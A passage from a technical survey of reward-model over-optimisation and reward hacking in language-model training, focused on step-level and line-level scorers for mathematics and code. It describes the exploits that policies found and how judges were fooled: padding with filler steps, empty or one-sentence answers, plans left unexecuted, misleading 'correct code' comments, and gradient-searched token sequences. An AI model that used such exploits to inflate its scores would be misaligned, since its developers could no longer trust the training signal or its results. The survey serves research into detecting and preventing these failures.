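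More training data also helped, but only above a threshold. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size predicted the gold model's choices little better than chance (a validation loss of 0.693). One pass over 2,000 comparisons gave a loss of 0.686, and four passes over the same data gave 0.684. One pass over 8,000 different comparisons lowered it to 0.655. Repeating the data made no difference to the gold score after optimisation either, while new data improved it substantially. The 2,000 threshold is specific to this task and these models, but for line scorers too, extra training on the same labelled programs may not substitute for new ones.

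Policy size had surprisingly little effect on over-optimisation. A 6-billion-parameter policy started from a higher gold score than the 1.2-billion one and gained less from optimisation, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was nearly the same. These results held with both a 12-million and a 3-billion-parameter proxy. If they were general, developers could train a stronger coding model against an existing scorer without the gold score peaking at a lower KL divergence.

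Results from two policy sizes in 2022 are weak evidence for that conclusion. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026), which collects evidence on how alignment problems change with scale, cites work in which more capable agents often reached higher proxy rewards but lower true rewards than weaker ones. Gao and colleagues also thought their models were too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately, and warned that the fitted laws might not hold for models that could.

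### The same shape without a separate reward model

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) tested three methods that train the policy directly on pairs of responses ranked by people, without a separate reward model: direct preference optimisation (DPO), which is the best known, and two variants with different loss functions, IPO and SLiC. In all three, the reward is implicit, and a response scores higher the more probable the policy has made it relative to the reference model. The policy writes no new responses during training, so it cannot find errors in the reward by trial and error.

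Rafailov and colleagues trained policies with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using seven strengths of the KL constraint for each size. GPT-4 judged how often the summaries beat human-written ones. With looser constraints, the win rate first rose and then fell. Many of the loosely constrained runs did best after only a quarter of the training data.

The reinforcement learning formula fitted these win rates well, but a quadratic in d, the shape of the best-of-n formula, fitted about equally well. The evidence for the rise and fall is therefore stronger than the evidence for the logarithm in the formula. People ranked the training pairs but GPT-4 judged the outcome, so part of the decline could come from disagreement between them. The gold-reward design avoids this problem by using one model both to label the data and to judge the result.

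Policy size mattered more than in the earlier experiments. The 1-billion-parameter policy began to over-optimise almost at once, while the largest one, trained with IPO, showed little or no decline. In direct methods the policy is also the implicit reward model, so enlarging one enlarges the other, and larger reward models were also more robust in the earlier experiments. This may explain why the result seems to contradict Gao and colleagues' finding on policy size. The smaller policies also relied more heavily on response length, a simple feature that is easy to exploit, but correcting for length did not stop the over-optimisation.

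Rafailov and colleagues explain how a policy can drift without sampling anything new. If a dataset ranks response A above response B once and B above A once, the DPO loss is equally low for a policy that splits its probability between A and B and for one that always gives a third, unranked response. Real datasets leave almost all possible responses unranked. A line scorer has the same problem, because its labels don't cover most of the lines a policy could write.

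### Mathematics, where correctness is checkable

Both experiments used another model's scores to measure quality. *Evaluating Robustness of Reward Models for Mathematical Reasoning* (Kim, Kang and colleagues, 2024) applied the gold-reward design to mathematics and also tracked the share of problems that the policy answered correctly at the first attempt. Over-optimisation appeared in both measures, under both best-of-n and PPO. With proxies trained on less data, performance peaked at a lower KL divergence. Of the gold-reward experiments, this one is the closest to code, where the pass rate corresponds to the share of correct answers.

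Kim and colleagues also tried to identify fragile reward models before training on them. In an existing benchmark, RewardBench, a model must score one correct mathematical solution above one incorrect solution. In their replacement, RewardMATH, it must score one correct solution above nine incorrect ones. Models that did well on RewardMATH showed less over-optimisation, whereas RewardBench scores barely predicted it, and one of RewardBench's top-ranked models over-optimised rapidly.

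Gao and colleagues hypothesised, on weak evidence, that proxies with equal validation loss are equally robust. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) bears on this hypothesis. It found that reward models of similar accuracy could produce policies of different quality, and that accuracy may not fully reflect over-optimisation. High accuracy on held-out prefixes is therefore poor assurance that a line scorer is safe to train on. A harder test, with one good continuation among many plausible bad ones, would probably be more informative. A follow-up, *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization* (Kim, Kang and colleagues, 2025), cautioned against designing a benchmark solely to predict over-optimisation, because that made it worse at predicting some other results.

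### A law for the amount of data

Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for the effect of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, proposed one in September 2026. If K is the permitted KL divergence and M the number of comparisons, the best achievable gain in true reward grows roughly as

√min(log M, K).

The argument starts with the best of N independent, normally distributed values, which exceeds the average by about σ√(2 log N), where σ is their standard deviation. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, so they cannot help a policy find anything better than the best of those. Limiting KL divergence to K separately limits the gain to σ√(2K), and the smaller limit applies. K should therefore grow with the logarithm of M, increasing by only about 0.7 nats each time the number of comparisons doubles.

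Aouad and colleagues tested the formula using a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They trained the proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons, and about a third of the prompts concerned code. For the smallest proxy, √log M explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gold reward, compared with 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. Log M explained 99.0%, too close to √log M to separate the two, but √log M fit better for the larger proxies.

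The returns on extra data are small under this law. If the gain were exactly proportional to √log M, raising the number of comparisons 500-fold, from 600 to 300,000, would increase the gain by only 40%.

The law describes the height of the peak but not the decline that follows. Aouad and colleagues also did not train a policy, which they list as future work. They selected or reweighted responses from a fixed pool of 8,192 per prompt, which allows a KL divergence of about 8 under best-of-n. Since reinforcement learning uses KL divergence much less efficiently, a developer cannot simply adopt the recommended K as a limit for PPO.

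Label noise did little harm in these experiments. Random errors reversed 33.6% of the labels in the largest dataset, but the trend still held, with a slightly looser fit. This is only partly reassuring for line scorers, because their labels contain systematic errors on hard problems. Collecting more labels from the same policy would repeat those errors.

### From whole responses to lines

The closest step-level counterpart to the gold-reward design is an older study, *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023). It trained a large process reward model on about 800,000 human labels for steps in mathematical solutions. The large model then labelled steps to train much smaller reward models, counting a step as wrong if it put the chance of an error above 20%. Small models trained on these step labels picked correct solutions more often than those trained on one label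 per solution, at every amount of data tested.

In a separate comparison of large scorers, the one trained on whole solutions did slightly worse on the easiest fifth of problems as the number of candidates rose, while the step-level scorer showed no such decline. This is some evidence that step labels make a scorer more robust, but the optimisation pressure was mild. Even choosing the best of 1,860 candidates corresponds to a KL divergence of only 6.5, and the policy stayed fixed. Lightman and colleagues multiplied the step probabilities together, so an extra step could never raise a solution's score, whereas an extra line can raise a sum of line scores.

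No published experiment appears to apply the full gold-reward design to step-level rewards. Such an experiment would use a gold model to label individual steps or lines, train a smaller scorer on those labels, run reinforcement learning on the scorer's ratings and track the gold score throughout. Kim and colleagues' best-of-n curves covered process reward models, but best-of-n selection leaves the policy unchanged.

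The rise and fall will probably carry over to line scorers, because its main cause, a policy moving away from the scorer's training data, does not depend on how often the policy is scored. The position of the peak is much less certain. Frequent scoring could help if the scorer's errors were independent. For example, if the noise in one rating had the same variance as the true reward, half of a selected gain would be real, and averaging ten such ratings would raise that share to 91%. But a scorer that overrates one kind of comment will overrate it on every line where it appears, and averaging does not remove shared errors.

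Line rewards may also make true quality peak earlier in training. A single score per response spreads the credit for an overrated phrase across all the text, whereas a separate reward for each line can reinforce the overrated line directly, so the policy may need fewer steps to exploit it. *Reward Under Attack* reports that models trained on step-level scores in mathematics earned nearly perfect ratings while solving fewer than 4% of problems.

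Coding runs are safer than these experiments in one respect, because the usual objective for code adds the unit-test result to the line scores, whereas none of the policies here received any true reward during training. The gold-reward runs therefore most resemble training on problems where every sampled program fails its tests and the scorer alone ranks them. The pass rate on such problems starts at zero and cannot fall, so over-optimisation would have to show up as failures on other problems that the policy could previously solve.

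## Stress tests of step-level scorers

In a stress test, researchers try to make a scorer give wrong ratings before anyone relies on it in training. *Reward Under Attack* applies three increasingly aggressive tests to open process reward models for mathematics: edits to existing solutions, an automatic search for text that raises the score, and reinforcement learning with the score as the only reward.

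The models come from two families. Skywork-o1-Open-PRM, which has 1.5 or 7 billion parameters, estimates after each step how likely the solution is to succeed. Its rating for a solution is the score after the last step. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B looks for the first wrong step, so its rating for a solution is the lowest step score. Skywork's task is closer to that of Dai and colleagues' line scorer.

### Editing existing solutions

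For the first test, GPT-4o edited solutions from ProcessBench, a set of math solutions in which people had marked the errors. Four kinds of edit left the reasoning intact: rewording a step, lengthening it, shortening it, and rearranging its contents. On average, these edits changed the two 7B models' ratings by 0.04 or less, and few individual ratings changed by more than 0.1.

The other four edits should have lowered the ratings sharply. The table gives the average change in rating, where the maximum rating is 1.

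| Edit | Qwen 7B | Skywork 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Different numbers in the question | −0.85 | −0.45 |
| Invented assumption in the solution | −0.78 | −0.15 |
| Unrelated question | −0.32 | −0.20 |
| No question at all | −0.07 | −0.20 |

Many solutions with invented assumptions lost the full point under Qwen and many others lost almost nothing, so the average represents neither group well. The results are harder to interpret when a solution is paired with an unrelated question, such as a solution about how far Jeff walks to work paired with a question about the length of a rope. The paper describes Skywork as reliably penalising such mismatches, with a peak near −0.8, and Qwen as largely missing them. But the averages suggest the opposite, so the safest conclusion is that neither scorer catches them consistently.

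The gap on invented assumptions may partly reflect what each scorer learned to predict. In the paper's example, the edit to a remainder calculation adds the unfounded assumption that two numbers are both greater than 20. The calculation can still reach the right answer, so a model that predicts success may penalize the edit less than a model that detects wrong steps.

A line scorer with the same weakness would give high ratings to a tidy program that solves a similar but different problem. If no sampled program passes the tests, the tidy program could outrank a clumsy attempt at the right problem.

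### Searching for text that raises the score

The second test used the scorer's gradients, which measure how its output responds to small changes in its input. The researchers used them to search for a sequence of up to 100 tokens that would raise the average rating of eight wrong solutions when added to each. The solutions were to problems from the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a difficult competition for high-school students. The researchers then added the same tokens to eight wrong solutions to problems from the 2025 competition.

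The smallest scorer was easy to fool. Its average rating rose from 0.24 to 0.95 on the original solutions and from 0.31 to 0.92 on the new ones. The 7B model in the same family raised its rating only slightly, from 0.29 to at most 0.35. Qwen's rating fell from 0.66 without added tokens to 0.44 with 100 added tokens.

*Reward Under Attack* says Qwen resisted the attack because of the minimum rule. Text after a wrong step cannot raise the lowest score, so the researchers had to insert the tokens before the solution, where they could help only by changing how the model rated the wrong step. But the search for higher scores ended below its starting point, so it may also have worked badly, and a better search might succeed. The samples are also small, and Qwen's average score for the wrong solutions without added tokens was 0.66 in one set of eight and 0.29 in the other.

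A policy in training cannot access the scorer's gradients and is unlikely to find one particular sequence of 100 tokens by chance, but it may not need the exact sequence. For the smallest scorer, the high-reward region around the optimised tokens was 2.2 times as large as the region around random tokens. In a program, such text could go in a comment, which can contain almost any words without affecting what the program does.

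### Training on the score alone

For the third test, the researchers trained a 1.5-billion-parameter policy with GRPO on the 2024 AIME problems. The scorer's rating was the only reward, and they tracked the share of correct answers separately.

With the 1.5B Skywork scorer, the reward climbed from about 0.1 to above 0.8, while accuracy never exceeded 3 to 4%, or about one of the 30 problems in a year's AIME. With the Qwen scorer, the reward reached 1.0 within the first 100 steps and accuracy dropped to zero. The policy had learned to answer every problem with the single sentence "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step." The sentence makes no mathematical claim, so it contains no wrong step and its lowest step score is perfect.

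This is the same exploit as the two-line stub in the theory section, which keeps a high score by stopping before anything can go wrong. The policy found it quickly. Chat models already begin many answers with a sentence like this, so the policy probably only had to learn to stop there. Coding models also have habitual openings, such as import statements and comments that restate the task.

The scorer that resisted the gradient search failed completely in training. The search could only add text to a wrong solution, so the wrong step remained and kept the minimum score low, but the policy could leave out the solution altogether. A stress test for a line scorer should therefore delete lines as well as insert them. The researchers did not train a policy against the 7B Skywork model, so it is unknown whether its resistance to added tokens would have held up better.

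The policy trained on Skywork's ratings wrote elaborate but wrong solutions. To measure how much of its higher reward came from style, the researchers reworded its answers to the 2025 problems while keeping the mathematics the same. The average rating was 0.246 for the original policy's answers, 0.641 for the trained policy's answers, and 0.472 for the reworded answers. Rewording therefore removed 0.169 of the 0.395 that training had added, or 43%, and *Reward Under Attack* attributes this share to style.

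The remaining 57% of the gain survived rewording, but the policy still solved almost nothing, so this share is not evidence of better reasoning. It could come from steps that resemble progress however they are phrased. The 43% attributed to style is approximate. In the first test, rewording ordinary solutions lowered the 7B Skywork model's ratings by 0.02 on average. If the effect on the 1.5B model's ratings is similar, the share due to style falls to about 38%. Rewording the original policy's answers too would have controlled for this effect.

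Even after that correction, rewording mattered far more here than in the first test. The two tests used Skywork models of different sizes, which may explain part of the difference. But training also selects for phrasing that the scorer overrates, so a scorer that is insensitive to the wording of ordinary solutions can still reward the wording that a policy learns. Editing ordinary solutions may not reveal this weakness.

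The setup of these runs made hacking likely. The policy was small, nearly all the problems were too hard for it, and it received no reward for correct answers. It could hardly earn more by reasoning better, whereas a stronger policy on easier problems might have done so. The results are good evidence against using these scorers as the only reward, but they do not show what happens when a scorer supplements a test of the final answer. For code, as with the two-line stub, a reward for passing tests would remove the advantage of an empty answer only where the policy passes them often enough.

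### Adding steps

Another study found Qwen's scorer much more sensitive to length. *EST-PRM* (Shihab, Afrin et al., 2026) tested five step-level scorers on 4,687 mathematical solutions, using edits that kept the final answer unchanged. Adding redundant steps, such as restatements and extra checks, raised Qwen's rating by more than 10% in 47.6% of cases. That threshold is relative, so an increase from 0.050 to 0.056 counts.

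The two findings are compatible. *Reward Under Attack* made existing steps wordier and used the lowest step score as the rating. Shihab and colleagues inserted whole new steps, and their explanation assumes that the rating is an average. They also reordered steps that did not depend on each other. For another scorer, Math-Shepherd, this lowered the correlation between rating and correctness by 0.15, from 0.38. Independent lines of code can often be reordered too, so a line scorer could have the same problem.

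Shihab and Afrin (2026), in *Quality-Diversity Stress Tests for Process Reward Models*, compared the average and the minimum on Qwen's scorer. They started from 107 correct solutions to grade-school problems and looked for edits that made the final answer wrong but raised the rating. A typical successful edit replaced the answer and then added several confident sentences claiming to verify it. Under the average, 44 edited solutions scored higher than their correct originals, by as much as 0.294, compared with only one under the minimum.

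The confident tone was unnecessary. In a control experiment, padding without content also raised the average, while corrupting the solution without padding it never did. The minimum was less protective on harder problems, where 19 edits succeeded against it, compared with 41 against the average. But the largest increase was only 0.020 under the minimum, compared with 0.232 under the average.

Shihab and Afrin also retrained the scorer on edits that had inflated its ratings. In their most careful comparison, the share of problems with a successful attack fell from 14.8% to between 3.7% and 7.4%. The largest rating increase from an attack fell from 0.33 to about 0.2. All the successful attacks used the same kind of padding, so the comparison provides little evidence about resistance to new exploits.

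In one experiment, the researchers' software could not read a Skywork model's scores and recorded zero every time. They discarded the run, but the zeros could easily have looked like perfect robustness.

### Judges and reward models for code

No published stress test appears to target a scorer of individual lines of code. The closest evidence comes from models that judge whole programs without running them.

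For *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover*, Moon, Hwang and colleagues (2025) collected 200 correct and 200 incorrect programs in each of five languages, written by people for beginners' programming contests. They removed the original comments, then made changes that did not affect what the programs did. The table shows how often GPT-4o accepted the Python programs as correct.

| Change | Correct programs accepted | Incorrect programs accepted |
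|---|---|---|
| None | 84.7% | 36.9% |
| Comment saying "correct code" | 92.2% | 49.0% |
| Random variable names | 87.3% | 44.6% |
| One function that is never called | 77.7% | 32.8% |
| Comments describing the wrong task | 60.5% | 17.5% |

A two-word comment got about half of the incorrect programs accepted. The effect was larger for Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, which accepted 16.5% of incorrect Python programs without the comment and 41.9% with it. Adding a single unused function had no consistent effect across models, but larger amounts of dead code increased acceptance. With eight unused functions, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash accepted 53% of incorrect programs, up from 36.5%.

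Moon and colleagues also asked Gemini to write test cases before giving its verdict. This reduced the effect of the "correct code" comment on incorrect programs from 11.7 to 6.7 percentage points, but lowered accuracy on unaltered programs from 71.6% to about 67%. Gemini only reasoned about the test cases, whereas training software can run them.

Those judges are now old, and *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026) cites evidence that models which reason before answering judge code better. It also describes a test of twelve current models on hardware designs. All but one missed at most 3.5% of the buggy designs, though some rejected more than half of the correct ones. Nobody had disguised the bugs in that test, so it doesn't show that the newer models would ignore a misleading comment. Small models still have the older weakness. *Bias in the Loop* (2026) tested two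 judges with 3 and 4 billion parameters, one specialised in code, and found that accuracy collapsed when cues such as claims of authority conflicted with the truth.

*Aletheia* (Venkatkrishna, Paul and Gurevych, 2026) found that size and long reasoning both helped models judge code that had been altered to mislead them. The researchers trained models to pick the one correct program from a list of two to five, where guessing succeeds 32% of the time, then changed the lists so that incorrect programs looked better and correct ones looked worse. Accuracy fell from 88.0% to 83.7% for a 14-billion-parameter model that could reason for up to 16,384 tokens, and from 63.5% to 54.2% for a model of the same size with short reasoning. A 1.5-billion-parameter model with short reasoning dropped to the level of guessing.

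At the full 16,384 reasoning tokens per line, rating a 100-line program would take 1.6 million tokens, and training requires ratings for many thousands of programs. In practice, a line scorer therefore has to produce each score almost immediately.

*Themis* (Paul, Gurevych and Glavaš, 2026) used altered programs from the same test to evaluate reward models, including many that output a score without reasoning first. Each model had to rate a correct program above an incorrect one, so guessing would succeed half the time. Two models with 8 billion parameters had accuracies of 80% and 79% on an ordinary benchmark of code quality. On the altered Python programs, the general-purpose model fell to 58%, while the one specialised in code scored 75%. The best model, with 32 billion parameters, reached 83%. Specialised training can therefore make a fast scorer more robust, but accuracy on an ordinary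 benchmark does not show which scorers have benefited.

Even at 83%, about one pair in six is in the wrong order. These edits were also designed in advance rather than tuned to a particular scorer, as a policy's output would be.

*reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) tests leading reward models on 28 kinds of edits to code and other text. One edit that is especially relevant to line scorers adds the comment "bad" after every line of the better program and "good" after every line of the worse one. The models lost accuracy across the edits, in many cases falling below chance, and adversarial edits like this one usually reduced accuracy the most.

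Misleading comments could increase a policy's reward even more when each line is scored separately. A whole-program judge scores the program once, but a line scorer has a comment at the top of the program in its input each time it rates a later line, so the comment could raise many ratings even if the developer gives no reward for comment lines. Removing comments before scoring would prevent this, but it would also remove any useful planning they contain, and it would not address misleading variable names or unused functions.

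## Training runs with step-level scorers in mathematics

The training runs in *Reward Under Attack* used the scorer's rating as the only reward, and they failed. Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024) had already tried this without success in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*.

Their main policy was Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, a small open model from Alibaba. They trained it with PPO, giving 5 points for a correct final answer and adding the scorer's rating, between 0 and 1, at the end of every step. The scorer's labels came from the same kind of sampling that Dai and colleagues used for code. A step counted as correct if at least one of eight continuations from it reached the right answer.

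Before training, the policy solved 24.9% of the test problems in MATH, a standard collection of competition problems, using greedy decoding (always choosing the most probable next token). Training on the outcome reward alone raised this to 30.6%. When step scores were added to the outcome reward, accuracy fell to 11.2% after one pass through the training problems and fell further in later passes.

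In one example of the learned behavior, the policy was asked for the tenth term of a sequence. It began with steps such as "Understand pattern", "Find known numbers" and "Establish formula", which the scorer rated between 0.96 and 0.98. Many more short steps followed, and the last ones were single words or emoji. The answer's return was 146.42, so it must have had more than 140 steps, because each step adds at most 1 and a correct answer adds 5.

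The scorer correctly gave the last steps low ratings, including 0.12 for "ready" and 0.13 for "nothing", but these were still positive, so every extra word added to the return. On the scale from −1 to +1 that Dai and colleagues used, a rating of 0.13 would become −0.74, and the word would reduce the return. The opening steps would still add almost a full point each, so a different scale stops only the crudest padding.

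Gao, Xu and colleagues also tried a learned model that rated whole solutions. Adding its score to the outcome reward left accuracy at 30.6%, probably because the training software already checked whether each answer was right.

### Three kinds of repetition

Checking a remedy with a full training run is expensive, so the researchers first used a cheaper test. They took a correct solution to a problem about sharing 220 baseball cards and padded it in three ways. One version added empty steps such as "Step done." at the end, another repeated a step from the middle, and the third repeated the last sentence, which gives the answer. A reward rule fails the test if any padded version has a higher return than the original.

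The plain sum and a length penalty, which subtracts an amount for each step, both failed badly on the empty steps and the repeated middle step. On the repeated last sentence, the length penalty and length normalisation, which divides the total by the number of steps, both scored the padded version higher than the unpadded one once there were enough copies.

Length normalisation is the mean rule from the theory section. If a solution's steps score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.9, the mean is 0.8. Adding seven more copies of the last step raises it to 0.87. Empty steps probably lower the mean, but restating a correct answer can raise it because the added step contains no errors.

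With a fixed penalty per step, any step rated above the penalty still increases the total reward. The paper's formula multiplies the penalty by the step number, so later steps are penalized more, but repeating steps still increases the total until the multiplied penalty equals the rating. With a base penalty of 0.01 and a rating of 0.9, that happens at step 90. A base penalty large enough to stop repetition early would also penalize solutions that need many steps.

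### Clip and Delta

Gao, Xu and colleagues proposed two rules that put a ceiling on the return. Write sₖ for the scorer's rating of step k, and K for the number of steps. The first rule, Clip, chooses a threshold η and pays

rₖ = min(sₖ − η, 0).

A step rated above the threshold η receives a reward of 0, and a step rated below it receives its rating minus η. If η is 0.8, a restated answer rated 0.95 receives 0, while "ready", rated 0.12, receives −0.68. Because no step has a positive reward, the total cannot exceed 0, and padding a solution with extra steps cannot raise it.

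The second rule, Delta, subtracts the next step's rating from the current one:

rₖ = sₖ − sₖ₊₁ for steps before the last two,

rₖ = sₖ for the second-to-last step, and

rₖ = 0 for the last step, which the outcome reward already covers.

Adding up the rewards from step k onward gives

(sₖ − sₖ₊₁) + (sₖ₊₁ − sₖ₊₂) + … + (s_K₋₂ − s_K₋₁) + s_K₋₁ = sₖ.

The later ratings all cancel, so the return from step k is λsₖ + U, where λ is the weight on the scorer and U is the outcome reward. For the last step, the return is just U. Writing 140 more steps after step k does not add to the credit for step k.

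Delta resembles potential-based shaping but subtracts in the opposite order. If a step raises the rating from 0.5 to 0.9, a rule that rewards progress gives that step +0.4, whereas Delta gives the step before it −0.4. *Rewarding Progress* (Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) defined the reward for progress as the chance of success after a step minus the chance before it. It measured that chance by having a separate model finish the solution, because measuring progress with the policy's own completions leads to the same update as the outcome reward alone. Restating the question then earns nothing if the separate model succeeds equally often before and after. In the paper's experiments, adding this reward made training five to six times as sample-efficient as training with a learned outcome scorer and raised accuracy by more than 6%.

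The direction of the subtraction affects whether the ratings can change which policy is best. They cannot under potential-based shaping with a reward at the end. Under Delta, each step's return includes its own rating, so the ratings can still do this, even when they are wrong. Suppose the policy can write either a filler step rated 0.98 or a necessary step rated 0.70. These runs weight the scorer by 1 and a correct answer by 5, so the filler has the higher return unless it lowers the chance of success by more than 5.6 percentage points. Applying Clip before Delta removes the filler's rating advantage when both ratings are above the threshold.

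Training with Clip alone reached 30.3% on MATH, and training with Delta alone reached 30.7%. Combining them reached 31.4%, the best result with greedy decoding, and solved 43 more of the 5,000 test problems than training with the outcome reward alone. The normalisation from *DeepSeekMath* only postponed the collapse: accuracy was 29.7% after two passes and 12.4% after five.

The combined method's benefit over the outcome reward was also small on other models. Across five more Qwen models of 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, it changed greedy accuracy on MATH by between −0.4 and +0.7 points. With randomly sampled answers, the gain was 0.4 to 1.8 points. The two rules clearly prevented the harm caused by the plain sum, but there is weaker evidence that the policy then learned much from step scores that it could not have learned from answer checking.

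### Why the sum rewarded plans without solutions

In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) studied a harder case, in which few or no answers were verified during training. Their method, PURE, uses the minimum-based rule mentioned in the theory section. They trained a 7-billion-parameter scorer on the human step labels collected by Lightman and colleagues, then used it to train three Qwen models on about 8,000 MATH problems.

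The PURE paper illustrates the problem with summing step rewards using a solution from one of its training runs. The first three steps of the solution describe a plan, and the other six carry it out with several mistakes. The table gives the scorer's rating and the return for each step. The last column was calculated for this report with the setting that PURE used in training.

| Step | Rating | Return, sum | Return, approximate minimum |
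|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (plan) | 0.97 | 2.54 | −0.66 |
| 2 (plan) | 0.75 | 1.57 | −0.66 |
| 3 (plan) | 0.99 | 0.82 | −0.66 |
| 4 | 0.90 | −0.17 | −0.66 |
| 5 | −0.53 | −1.07 | −0.66 |
| 6 | 0.70 | −0.54 | −0.58 |
| 7 | −0.70 | −1.24 | −0.58 |
| 8 | −0.22 | −0.54 | −0.01 |
| 9 | −0.32 | −0.32 | −0.01 |

When the ratings are summed, the update makes the planning steps more likely and every solving step less likely. Step 4 is penalised despite its rating of 0.90 because its return includes the mistakes after it. Since calculating risks a penalty and planning doesn't, the policy can raise its reward by planning and never calculating. The scorer has rated the steps sensibly here, and the problem comes from adding the ratings up.

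PURE instead gives every step up to the worst one a return equal to the worst rating, and gives the steps after it 0. To do this without rewriting the training software, Cheng and colleagues replace each rating sᵢ with

sᵢ* = sᵢ · exp(−sᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(−sⱼ/T)

and then add up the new values as usual. The fraction is a weight, and the weights of all the steps sum to 1. A small temperature T puts nearly all the weight on the lowest rating. PURE used T = 0.1, and in the example step 7 then has 82% of the weight and step 5 has 15%. The returns up to step 7 come out near the true minimum of −0.70, and those after it are close to zero. The plan no longer profits from a failed solution.

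With Qwen2.5-Math-7B as the policy, runs that used the sum rule collapsed at step 25 (a step here is one update of the policy). By step 80, their average over five mathematics benchmarks had dropped to about 30%, from 39.5% before training. Verifying the answers to a tenth of the problems did not prevent this. With the minimum rule and no verified answers, training stayed stable past step 200, and the policy reached a given accuracy on MATH-500, a 500-problem subset of MATH, in about 30% of the steps required by training on verified answers alone. At step 270, however, the reward from the scorer jumped while the share of correct answers fell sharply. All the runs that relied only on the scorer eventually failed in this way.

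### Three exploits

Cheng and colleagues describe three kinds of reward hacking, each with its own cause. In the first, the policy plans a solution but doesn't carry it out. Asked to evaluate a trigonometric expression, one policy wrote seven steps with headings, explaining which identities to use, but never put in a number. Summing the step rewards caused this exploit.

In the second, the policy wrote its entire solution as a single step by leaving out blank lines, which the software treated as the ends of steps. The cause was a baseline that subtracted the average reward per step once for every step in the answer. If the other answers have three steps and a total reward of 0.6 each, the average is 0.2 per step. A one-step answer with the same total then gets an advantage of 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4, and a six-step answer gets 0.6 − 1.2 = −0.6. The GRPO example in the theory section had a similar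 flaw, but there the average reward was negative, so the longer program gained. Calculating the baseline per token, with the maximum answer length as a fixed divisor, solved the problem.

The third exploit was the most common when training used only the scorer, and it caused the failure at step 270. The policy replied "Thank you." or "Happy Birthday.", or wrote nothing. A scorer that processes text from left to right rates such a step without information about whether anything follows. *Reward Under Attack* later confirmed, with single-sentence answers, that the minimum rule cannot prevent this exploit.

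### Verifying a tenth of the answers

When answers are checked, the policy can earn more reward by finishing its solutions. Cheng and colleagues checked the answers to a random tenth of the problems, about 800, and used only the scorer on the rest. Qwen2.5-Math-7B then averaged 53.3% on the five benchmarks, compared with 49.3% with the scorer alone and 48.3% with every answer checked and no scorer. The other two policies improved by 2 and 3 points over the scorer alone.

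The mixed policy's reported 4-point lead over the scorer-only policy is unreliable. The five scores the paper lists for the scorer-only policy average 48.3%, not 49.3%. Nearly all of the lead comes from AMC23, a benchmark with only 40 problems, of which the mixed policy solved 33 and the scorer-only policy 24. On the other four benchmarks, the mixed policy's average was only 0.6 points higher. The scores also come from each run's best checkpoint, so they don't reflect what happened later in training.

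Verification can also reward repetitive answers if their result is correct. When Cheng and colleagues doubled the weight of the step scores in a mixed run, training collapsed at step 365. Until step 360, none of the answers marked correct was highly repetitive. At step 361, long, repetitive answers with a correct result began to appear, and they earned the full outcome reward. Five updates later, accuracy had crashed. The researchers tried withholding the outcome reward from these answers with a detector for repeated strings of text, but this helped little because the policy began to repeat itself in different words.

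### Later runs with the minimum rule

Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, ran PURE's published code with their own scorers and three random seeds per setting. With a scorer trained on the same human labels, all three policies hacked the reward, even when the software verified a tenth of the answers. Qwen2.5-Math-7B collapsed in fewer than 50 steps. In one run with the 1.5-billion-parameter policy, hacking began earlier with verified answers than without. The policies eventually wrote almost nothing, and the scorer rated a bare line break at about 0.65.

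The scorer-only runs used twice the learning rate of the original ones, which may have hastened their collapse. The learning rate cannot explain why the mixed runs failed, because it was the same as in the original mixed runs. The scorers also differed, as PURE's came from a model specialised in mathematics and the new one from a general model. Using verified rewards for a tenth of the training therefore protected it with PURE's scorer but not with the new one.

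Gadetsky and colleagues also built a scorer without human labels. They trained a general language model to match its own judgements of which step in a solution is the first wrong one. Of the three policies trained against this scorer, two finished training with no sign of hacking. The third began hacking it after about 100 training steps, by writing one correct solution step and stopping. The labelled and unlabelled scorers were equally good at picking the best of eight solutions, at 60.0% and 60.1%, so that test would not have revealed the difference in hacking.

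To find the cause, the researchers trained another scorer with ordinary supervision on labels that the unlabelled scorer had produced. The policy stopped giving empty answers and instead packed a complete solution into one long step. The labels seem to have affected which exploit the policy found more than the training procedure did.

Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2025), in *Linking Process to Outcome*, found that training with ordinary step scorers could make answers too long or too short. With two common kinds of scorer and no verified answers, the policy repeated itself at great length while the reward rose and accuracy fell. When the researchers took the logarithm of the ratings, which makes the reward for every imperfect step negative, answers shrank instead. Their own scorer estimates h, the probability that a step is the first to go wrong, and gives the step a reward of log(1 − h). These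 rewards add up to the logarithm of the estimated probability that the whole solution is right. Training on this reward stayed stable without verified answers and reached 77.8% on MATH-500, against 76.2% for training on verified answers alone. Using 1 − h as the reward made answers shrink even though every step then earned a positive amount, so the sign of the rewards is not enough to predict whether answers will grow or shrink.

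The same paper's comparison supports mixing in verified answers. PURE averaged 46.7% over six benchmarks with them and 42.2% without. Both versions scored 70% on AMC23, so the difference came from the other five benchmarks.

### Choosing a rule for lines of code

The case against summing scores is stronger for code than for mathematics. A policy that pads a mathematical solution to 140 steps eventually fails to give the right answer, so the outcome reward discourages padding to some extent. But a program can contain any amount of padding and still pass its tests. With the weights that Gao, Xu and colleagues used, six filler lines rated 0.9 each would add 5.4 points to the reward, more than passing the tests would.

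Clip, Delta and the minimum all remove that gain in reward, but none of these papers trained the same policy with each of the three. The evidence for Clip and Delta comes from runs that checked every answer, as unit tests do for code. When every sampled program for a problem fails, however, the tests give no useful signal, and training resembles PURE's runs without verified answers. PURE's verified problems were a random tenth that included both easy and hard ones, whereas in code the problems without a useful test signal are the hard ones.

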